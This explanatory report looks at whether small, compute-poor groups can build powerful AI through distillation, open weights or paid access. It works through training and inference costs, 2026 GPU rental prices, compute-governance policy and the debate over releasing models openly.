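# Whether Small Groups Without Much Compute Can Build Powerful AI from Models Others Trained

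## What training a model costs and what reusing one costs

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A developer finds good values for the parameters by training the model. Thousands of specialised chips process trillions of words of text in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text slightly better. This takes so much arithmetic that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford.

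All this spending produces a file. Whoever has the file can copy it for almost nothing, run it on a handful of chips, or train it a little further. If the developer sells access, people without the file can still query the model, at prices counted in dollars per million words.

A small group here means a person, an academic team or a start-up that can spend between about $10,000 and a few million dollars on computing. Such a group can't afford to train a leading model, but it may not need to if it can build on models that others have already trained. People disagree about how powerful an AI it could build this way.

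### Two formulas

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second is something else: the speed of a chip.) For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

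A token is a chunk of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The six comes from the work each parameter does for each token. When the model makes its prediction, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. A finished model only has to make the prediction:

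running compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those models only the active parameters count. Both formulas leave out smaller terms, such as the extra computation for very long inputs, but this hardly matters when the quantities being compared differ by a factor of millions.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a million tokens with it, which is several novels' worth of text, takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about one 45-millionth as much. By these formulas, training a model of any size takes as much arithmetic as using it to generate three times its training text, which here is 45 trillion tokens. A group that generated a billion tokens a year would need 45,000 years to generate that many.

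### What a budget buys

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Training runs don't reach full speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so 40% of the rated speed is a fair assumption. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so at 40% of that speed it performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

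The price of that hour changed considerably during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 in an index of completed rentals and a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October 2026. Three dollars is a reasonable round number between those two figures.

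Newer chips don't change the cost of computation much. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, an H200 for $4.56 and a B200 for $6.75, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so an operation costs about the same on either.

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This gives a sense of the compute used at the frontier, meaning the highest level of general AI ability that any developer has reached at a given date. The table compares three budgets with that estimate and with the worked example.

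| Budget | H100 hours at $3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 9 × 10²⁴ example | Share of Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3,300 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| $1 million | 330,000 | 4.7 × 10²³ | 5% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 33 million | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | about 5 times over | about 10% |

At $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy 7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 4.7 × 10²³, which doesn't change the argument. The worked example would cost about $19 million in rented H100 time, and compute on the scale of Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion. A company that buys its chips and keeps them in use for years pays less than the rental price.

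These sums cover one successful run. They leave out earlier experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, so they understate the cost of starting from scratch. The Grok 4 figure is also probably too low for frontier models in late 2026. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that frontier developers increasingly don't disclose how much compute they used for their flagship models.

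The bottom row of the table describes a different kind of organisation from the other two. A compute-poor laboratory, with about a tenth of a frontier developer's compute, may look small next to OpenAI or Google, but it has a hundred times the budget of a group with $1 million. Much of what people know about catching up cheaply comes from laboratories of that size, and someone would have to show that a result that took $100 million of compute carries over to a group with $1 million.

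### Three routes, and their prices

Reuse means building on a model that someone else paid to train, and there are three main ways to do it.

In distillation, a group trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from its written-out reasoning. If the group has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student is usually a model that already has some ability, because a few billion tokens of teacher output would not make an untrained model very capable.

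This takes little compute. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model above generates a billion tokens and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them once. The teacher uses 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the student 6 × 10¹⁹, which together take about 180 H100 hours and cost around $550. The real cost is higher, because chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting on memory. If the group has to buy the tokens from the teacher's developer, the text costs far more than the compute. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. At that price, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. The formulas don't predict how much ability the student would gain from them.

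A group can also start from open weights, the parameters of a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. The group can fine-tune the model by training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. It can also leave the weights unchanged and write a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks on its work.

Open models are free to download, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues work through two examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100s even in a reduced-precision version, and the chips alone cost about $200,000. DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs eight H200s, which cost about $256,000. A small group can rent the chips instead. At $3 per chip per hour, eight H100s cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for a month of running continuously,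 and eight H200s at the September price cost about $26,000 a month. Fully fine-tuning the Llama model takes much more hardware, because it requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about forty H100s. Cheaper methods train only a small set of added parameters, with some loss of performance in certain cases.

Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original large training run, and about 14% in the largest case they know of, setting aside one small robotics model. In the worked example, 1% is about $190,000 of H100 time and 14% is about $2.7 million, both within reach of a well-funded small group. These percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. The 1% figure is therefore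 a fair guide to the cost of adapting a model, but not to the cost of repeating everything a leading developer now does after the first stage.

Paid access is the remaining route. The weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and the customer uses the model by subscription or through a programming interface (API) that charges by the token. The customer can build a scaffold around the model, and some developers also sell a limited form of fine-tuning, but the developer decides what the model will answer and can change the terms or close the account.

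A million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-4, $15 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1.10 from DeepSeek V3 in early 2025, according to a comparison by Solaiman and colleagues. Those prices are now dated. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, estimates that running open models on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens in September 2026. Ornn sells data on chip prices, and its estimate assumes that the chips are never idle, whereas those of a small group with uneven demand sometimes will be. Still, the range is plausible, because the formula gives about $0.40 for the worked example at 40% of rated speed.

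In 2026, chip rental prices rose while token prices fell, so it became more expensive for a small group to train its own model and cheaper to use someone else's. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. She also said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia has an interest in saying that its old chips hold their value, but rental indexes also show prices rising.

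All of these routes require something from the developer who paid for the training. Distillation requires the model's outputs, which ordinarily means that the model is on sale or its weights are public. Fine-tuning on one's own machines requires the weights. Sastry and colleagues treat weight theft as a serious possibility, but a group that stays within the law depends on what developers choose to release.

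### What "build powerful AI" can mean

People who argue about whether small groups can build powerful AI often mean different achievements, and the costs above matter differently for each.

The least demanding way for a small group to get powerful AI is to use a system that others trained. A group that pays for an API, or rents eight chips to run an open-weight model, can do whatever that system can do, within the limits of its budget and the provider's rules. Whether the group has "built" anything is debatable, but that doesn't matter to someone worried about misuse, because the group has the ability either way.

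Matching the frontier some months late with a model of one's own is harder. The relevant measure is the lag between the frontier reaching a level of ability and the group reaching it. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the compute needed for a fixed level, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023, which falls every year as methods improve, from the compute needed for a frontier model, which keeps rising. A small group could therefore train a model as good as the GPT-4 of 2023 and be further behind the leaders than ever, so whether it has succeeded depends on whether the goal is a fixed level of ability or keeping up with the frontier.

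Reaching a new level of ability before anyone else is the hardest case. No teacher model has that ability and no published weights contain it, so reuse can supply only the starting point and somebody has to add the rest. Compute is not always the obstacle. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, which Sastry and colleagues put at two orders of magnitude below models like GPT-4. That much computation would cost at most about $210,000 on H100s at $3 an hour. This figure leaves out DeepMind's research staff and their earlier attempts, and DeepMind was far from a small group. AlphaFold 2 also performs only one task, so it is good evidence that the frontier of a narrow field can be reached cheaply, but not strong evidence about general ability.

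A yes or no answer usually depends on which of these meanings the speaker has in mind but hasn't stated. "Yes" is easy to defend if the question is about using a model, but very hard if it is about reaching a new general level of capability.

### Why the arithmetic matters to governments

Much of AI policy depends on whether small groups can build powerful AI from models others trained, because one of the main proposals for controlling AI is to control the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to recall. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find and count them and their owners can deny access to them. Very few companies make the most advanced ones. A government that monitors large computing clusters can therefore learn who is about to train a powerful model, and stop them if necessary.

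Compute governance works only if powerful AI needs large clusters. Sastry and colleagues write that it is more effective when a given level of ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. The assumption looks sound for frontier training. Finishing the worked example in ninety days takes about 2,900 H100s, and a run the size of the Grok 4 estimate would take about 160,000 over the same period. At the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a machine with eight such chips, the larger run draws about 200 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company or a government.

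The eight chips that run Llama 3.1 405B draw 10 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues accept that a single copy of a model can run on so little hardware that finding it is extremely difficult. They add in a footnote that people can compress or distil large models to run on more kinds of hardware, and can cheaply change a model's behaviour after training. They conclude from this that rules on using models can't be enough, and that governments must also monitor development, which uses large clusters.

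But reuse blurs the line between development and use. A group that fine-tunes open weights is developing a model, and it may do so with 1% of the original compute or less. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold. They still advise regulators to count only the main run, partly because nobody could keep re-measuring every model that other developers adapt. Legal thresholds are also well above the compute such work uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about $21 million of H100 time at the table's price.

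Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep coming from a few compute-rich developers for as long as more compute keeps producing more ability, so regulators should watch those developers. That is persuasive if the danger lies in the newest models, but much less so if it begins at some fixed level of ability, because the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. They themselves say that this slowly makes compute less governable. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules, largely to protect privacy and ordinary economic life, so the rules would deliberately not cover a small group working from someone else's model. If such a group can only match the frontier late, regulators have roughly the length of the lag to prepare for each new ability before it spreads, but if it could reach a new level first, they would be monitoring the wrong developers.

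## Three answers: small groups can keep up, compute decides, or access decides

Some people expect small groups to follow the frontier closely, whatever the leading developers do. Others think compute decides who can compete, and that cleverness can't make up for a large shortage of it. A third group accepts that only rich developers can train a leading model, but thinks everyone else's position depends on what those developers release. The three groups also mean different things by "build powerful AI".

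### Small groups will follow closely

Asya Bergal, in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), described a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence before anyone can build a safe kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Bergal's starting point was machine learning as she saw it in 2020: large organisations made most of the advances, but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. If that continued all the way to AGI, many people would be able to build it soon after the leaders. She thought this especially likely under four conditions:

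1. Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.
2. Progress in AI depends on better software more than on more compute.
3. Individuals can get hold of rapidly growing amounts of compute, and existing methods lead more directly to unsafe AGI than to safe AGI.
4. Organisations can't keep their software secret for long, either because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

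The second and fourth conditions, and the first half of the third, explain why many people could build AGI. The rest explains why their systems would be dangerous. So someone can accept Bergal's view that small groups will keep up but not share her alarm. She also considered a variant in which safe AGI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe systems that follow. She offered all of this as an intuition and asked readers whether to take it seriously.

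Six years later, the second condition looks weaker, because frontier developers have increased their training compute about fourfold a year. Developers are also much less open than they were when Bergal worried about how freely researchers shared their methods. But she didn't discuss open weights, which make several of her conditions unnecessary. A group that can download a finished model doesn't need to steal software, and whether software or compute held back the original developer matters little to that group.

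Another argument is based on price and doesn't depend on leaks. If a dangerous ability appears at a fixed level of performance, the falling cost of reaching that level will eventually bring it within a small group's budget. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 13 months). It also cites a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which puts the fall in cost at about a thousandfold over five years.

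A thousandfold improvement in five years is about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $1 million in a little over three years. The 8.4-month figure gives about 140-fold in five years, so the larger estimate presumably counts cheaper computing as well as better methods. But chip rents rose in 2026, so computing hasn't been getting cheaper. With better methods alone, the fall from $100 million to $1 million would take more than four and a half years.

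Falling prices also let more companies train dangerous models, which gives thieves more targets. A single leak is enough to put a model's file into circulation permanently.

Kembery uses "Big Compute" for the usual assumption that powerful models need enormous clusters that regulators can see. The alternative, "Proliferation", is a world of smaller models, hidden models, models with added tools, training spread over many sites, and open weights. These developments reinforce one another, since a small model is easier both to hide and to run on scattered machines. Kembery is cautious about the timing because efficiency gains may hit a ceiling and because better frontier models could make small ones either more or less attractive to build.

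Measurements in Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026) support this view. Puri downloaded scores for more than 5,000 language models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks, or standard tests. Puri then ranked by size all the models that had passed a given average score by a given date, and recorded the size of the one a quarter of the way up from the smallest. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

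Puri also estimated the compute needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns that were based on real cases and used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100, would be enough for even the highest estimates, and they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. The ordinary business and academic work that Puri tested took more compute than the campaigns. A government therefore couldn't stop the campaigns by lowering its compute limits without also stopping much legitimate work.

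Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for such campaigns, and that developers may tune models to the benchmarks. There is some evidence on the first point, including an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But Puri measured the cost of running small models, and Meta, a very large company, trained the Llama models in the data.

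So the first view is well supported if it means that small groups can use AI of a fixed level of ability and, after some delay, train it. Bergal's argument depends on the much stronger claim that small groups will stay close behind the leaders up to AGI. Falling prices don't establish this, because the leaders benefit from the same better methods and have far more compute to apply them to.

### Compute decides

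Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is about whether laboratories short of compute, mainly Chinese companies and developers of open models, can match or overtake the frontier with models of their own. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

If more compute makes better models, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute has to use it about ten times as effectively. It gains nothing on the rival from a method that helps both equally. This can be written as:

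effective gap = compute gap × (gain to the richer laboratory ÷ gain to the poorer one)

If a new method triples what both laboratories can do with their compute, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. To close the gap completely, one or more methods must together help the poorer laboratory ten times as much as the richer one. Epoch AI applies this test to three ways of catching up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models.

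Invention is the only one of the three that could put a laboratory with little compute ahead. Scarcity gives such a laboratory a reason to look for efficient methods, and it can take risks that a richer rival might avoid because a failed experiment on a huge training run is so expensive. DeepSeek, for instance, has produced several well-regarded improvements. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also help more as training runs get larger.

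The rich laboratories can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts early-career researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks compute-rich laboratories probably have the advantage in invention, if anyone does.

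The claim that small groups can copy advances is easier to defend. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another and reconstruct methods from partial public information, and just knowing that something is possible helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein model, about seven months after its release and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI calculates from the team's hardware and training time that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. That much compute would cost about $3,000 on H100s at $3 an hour, excluding earlier experiments.

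Of the cases here, RoseTTAFold came from the group closest to being truly small, but it does only one narrow task. The reasoning models are weaker evidence that small groups can keep up. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which followed o1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about $8.6 million of H100 time. A small group couldn't pay for that, although it could start from a model someone else had already trained.

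Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap, even for a laboratory with little compute. A laboratory that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would make progress in that time too. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from having to find out what works. The leaders can also copy the poorer laboratory, especially when it publishes its models and methods.

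Distillation passes the test best, because a frontier developer has no stronger model outside the company to learn from. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that training on frontier models' outputs shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. It concludes that laboratories with little compute probably can't make up their whole disadvantage, though it doesn't rule this out, particularly if someone makes another discovery as large as reasoning models. It calls its evidence limited, and the evidence on distillation is the patchiest.

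The argument applies even more strongly to a small group that trains from scratch. A group with $1 million can buy about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. If distillation narrows the gap fivefold, a group that was tenfold behind is still twofold behind, which is about six months of growth in frontier compute at fourfold a year. A group that was a thousandfold behind is still two-hundredfold behind, or nearly four years of growth.

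But a small group would normally download open weights instead of training from scratch. Epoch AI doesn't include this among the three ways of catching up that it tests, because it treats the developers of open models as competitors, not suppliers. Downloading easily passes the asymmetry test, because a frontier developer gains little from weights worse than its own, while a small group gets the results of a training run it could never have paid for. However, the benefit stops at the level of the best open model, which the small group doesn't control.

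### Access decides

According to the third view, the models a small group can access roughly determine what it can do. The reasoning is that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but running or adapting a finished one is cheap, and the developer chooses whether outsiders may do so. Release decisions therefore largely determine what small groups can do. This is mostly a claim about using powerful AI, and about how good a starting point a small group has for building its own.

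Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) uses case studies of nine language models to examine how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI described it in May 2020. Cottier defined these as text-predicting models of a similar design trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. He was 85% confident that over the next two years only companies with machine-learning research and more than $10 million in capital had publicly produced one, sometimes working with universities or state bodies. No academic group, very small company or independent collective had done it alone. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a markedly weaker model, trained with about a sixth of the compute.

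Compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, and $6 million in total. A group with only $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that just three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models.

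Meta then let researchers apply for OPT-175B's weights, and an international collaboration called BigScience published those of a similar model, BLOOM. These releases did more to spread the ability to run a GPT-3-like model than two years of falling training costs had. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people now had the means and skill to run one on their own set-up. Running BLOOM for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, cost about $240 in compute.

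These findings support the second view as well as the third, because small groups lacked the compute to train the models themselves. They also give the first view some support. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost around $660,000 on H100s at $3 an hour, so a well-funded small group could now pay for that run. But frontier training runs have also grown, and Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

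Replication probably also took longer than the estimated two years. Users found OPT-175B clearly worse than GPT-3 in practice, despite similar benchmark scores, and Cottier has since said that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view of what outsiders can do with open weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) They distinguish between progress in finding new applications, in safety research and at the frontier of ability. Open weights help most with applications, because many people can adapt a model to their own needs, and least at the frontier, where developers also need compute, data and scarce talent. Outside researchers do contribute ideas, but the large laboratories are best placed to use them. Access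 therefore gives a small group much more to work with, but the developer that published the weights can also absorb the group's improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

Access also comes in degrees. Toby Shevlane developed the idea of structured access, in which the developer keeps control of the model and lets outsiders do particular things with it. An ordinary API is the simplest form, and Seger and colleagues describe others. A research API would give vetted academics and auditors more freedom to fine-tune a model or examine it. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights to selected people after checking who they are and why they want them. In a staged release, the developer releases successively larger versions behind an API and watches how people use each one before releasing the next.

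Under structured access, a small group can use a powerful model, but the developer sets the terms. Seger and colleagues admit that developers may favour outsiders who support their commercial interests, and that researchers may not know which permissions to ask for. They suggest that an independent body with several kinds of members could decide who gets access. Weights shared through gated downloads can also leak. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's release of the first LLaMA model in March 2023 to show how hard it is to restrict who uses published weights.

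The third view can overstate the power of the leading developers, because a small group doesn't need the best developer to publish its weights as long as some developer with a good model does. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3's weights, but other organisations published similar models. Access depends on the least restrictive choice among the developers close enough to the frontier, and those choices can change. Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg made a public case for open models in July 2024, that Meta later appeared to move towards closed ones, and that by April 2026 it was planning to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, and Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

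### Whether spread is welcome

People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether it is good for small groups to have powerful AI. Bergal thought AGI was much more likely to end in catastrophe if more than a few well-resourced organisations could create it. Cottier also thought it would be beneficial on the whole for the top developers to publish less. Advocates of openness, by contrast, want to avoid a few organisations controlling a powerful technology.

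Kapoor and colleagues base their case for openness on what people can do with a model's weights but not through an API. Anyone who has the weights can change what the model will and won't do, so no single company decides this for everyone. A hospital or bank can fine-tune a model on confidential records without sending them to another firm. Developers can adapt models to languages that the original company neglected. All this lets more firms compete in the markets for AI products. It also reduces the risk that many products will depend on one model and fail together, as happened when researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors.

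Openness matters to researchers too. Some research on safety and on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also hinder research, such as studies that need a model to imitate how people really behave online, including abuse. Journalists, auditors and people harmed by a model may also find problems that its developer missed.

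Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that published weights guarantee these benefits. Some research also needs the training data, which developers of open models seldom release. These developers also don't see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that helps a closed developer improve its product.

They judge the dangers by marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and found that most didn't establish the marginal risk.

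Seger and colleagues accept that openness has benefited software and that releasing AI models has mostly done more good than harm so far. They worry about future models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. With ordinary software, publication tends to help defenders, because many people look for bugs and the fixes are usually simple. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Attackers can strip out a model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful abilities, while defenders have to find flaws that are hard to understand and harder to repair. A developer can't take the weights back or make people install a repaired version, and anyone using the model to do harm has good reason not to install one.

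Seger and colleagues conclude that developers should keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first, and pursue the benefits of openness in other ways. They also doubt that open weights do much to spread power over AI. They argue that open weights let more people develop applications but give the public little say in how companies and governments use or regulate the technology. They would give the public more say through regulation and democratic control over developers' major decisions.

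The two sides agree on most points about how open release works. Kapoor and colleagues also say that publication is irreversible, that users can fine-tune safeguards away, and that developers can't easily monitor what happens to open models. Fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a model to its records, but it also lets someone else remove the model's refusals. The two sides differ over the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that open models add to the risk, while Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment before a developer makes a release it can't undo.

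People from both sides signed *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), including Seger and two of Kapoor's co-authors, Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron. The signatories agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate place, that some future models might call for restricted release, and that they knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. They called that last judgement tentative, and it covers only models released by July 2024. They also wrote that release decisions rest on imperfect information and so depend on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. More evidence about what small groups can do would clarify this dispute, but it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

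### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts, so evidence could change people's minds. It is unclear how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can learn from its outputs. If the student can learn nearly everything, then anyone who sells access to a frontier model is also selling most of what it takes to copy it, and compute matters less than Epoch AI thinks. If students learn mainly the skills that benchmarks test, small groups will look closer to the frontier than they are.

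It is also unclear how much a small group can add to public weights. Seger and colleagues count fine-tuning as applying a model, not as progress at the frontier, because a fine-tuned model's performance rests on abilities the original model already had. If they are right, the best open model limits what a small group can build. If tools, repeated attempts and training that takes little compute can add substantially new abilities, small groups can go further, and people who judge a release by the model's abilities on the day of publication will underestimate what they are releasing.

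AI systems can do AI research, so a small group can now buy research labour by the token. Epoch AI expects automated research to favour the leaders, who can run more copies of better models on their own research and could pull further ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same. Kembery suggests an opposing "slipstream effect", in which frontier models discover more efficient methods that reduce the compute everyone else needs. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the discoveries leave the company that made them. It also depends on how much of AI research is thinking and writing code, which a small group can buy by the token, and how much is large experiments, which would still require it to pay for the compute.

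These uncertainties make it harder to tell whether the lag between the frontier and small groups is shrinking. Supporters of the first view point to the falling cost of any fixed level of ability, as Pilz, Heim and Brown do in describing an "access effect", but that cost can fall for years while the lag stays the same or grows. When Epoch AI compared open models with the frontier, the lag looked roughly constant. Most of the developers in that comparison are far larger than a small group, so it shows how long a small group has to wait to download a better model, but is weak evidence of what the group could train itself.

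Finally, the views differ on whether developers can keep small groups out by withholding models. On the third view, a developer that keeps a model to itself prevents small groups from using it, copying its outputs or adapting its weights. Bergal doubted that organisations could keep secrets for long. Rethink Priorities found that delays of several months in publishing GPT-3 and a DeepMind model called Gopher probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. It also found that datasets, software tools and published methods helped others build similar models without the original weights. Developers would therefore have to withhold more than the model itself, and this would work only until another developer reached the same level and chose not to withhold its model.

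## How much ability passes to a model trained on another model's outputs

Distillation requires only a teacher model's outputs, so a group can use it to build on a closed model and still have weights of its own. How much ability the student model gains depends on how much of the teacher's ability shows in those outputs, and how much of that a cheaper model can learn. The results looked poor in 2023 but improved sharply in 2025, when students began to train on the written-out reasoning of stronger models.

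### How a student learns from a teacher

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. They first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources to use as prompts. More than half were mathematics problems from one large dataset, and the rest included science olympiad questions and part of Stanford's doctoral exam in statistics. They then used Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model, through its API to generate reasoning and a solution for each question.

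Muennighoff and colleagues then removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581. They also dropped every question that either of two open Qwen models from Alibaba could already solve, because the student would learn little from it. That left 24,496. They started the final set with a few hundred hand-picked examples, then repeatedly chose a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000. They didn't require correct solutions, because they wanted the student to learn how to work through a problem, and their grader accepted only 53.6% of the final set.

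Finally, the team trained the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. This took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. Sets of 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave much worse results on a mathematics test than the filtered 1,000, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the filtered set.

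Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the student gave a low probability to the token it should have predicted. If a group has only the teacher's text, the loss for one token is:

loss = −log q(t)

Here t is the token the teacher wrote, and q(t) is the probability the student gave it beforehand. A group that has the teacher's weights can also see the probability p(a) that the teacher gave to every token a in its vocabulary, and can use all of them:

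loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a), summed over every token a

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) train their student models with this second loss in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Its general version includes a "temperature" that flattens or sharpens both sets of probabilities, but they set it to 1, where it has no effect.

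Suppose the next word should be the capital of Australia. The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the text-only loss is 0.51, and it keeps falling until the student gives Canberra 100%. The full loss is 0.60, and it reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. The student can learn how plausible a mistake Sydney is from one example with the full probabilities, but from text alone it would have to see the teacher answer many times before Sydney turned up in 8% of the answers. Text carries the same information on average, but a group needs more of it.

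Paid access usually provides only text, although some APIs have also returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Some researchers use the word "distillation" only for training on the full probabilities, and Epoch AI calls the looser use inaccurate. Several developers also hide their models' written-out reasoning and show customers only the answer or a summary, so a student model can't learn directly from that reasoning.

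### From copied style to copied reasoning

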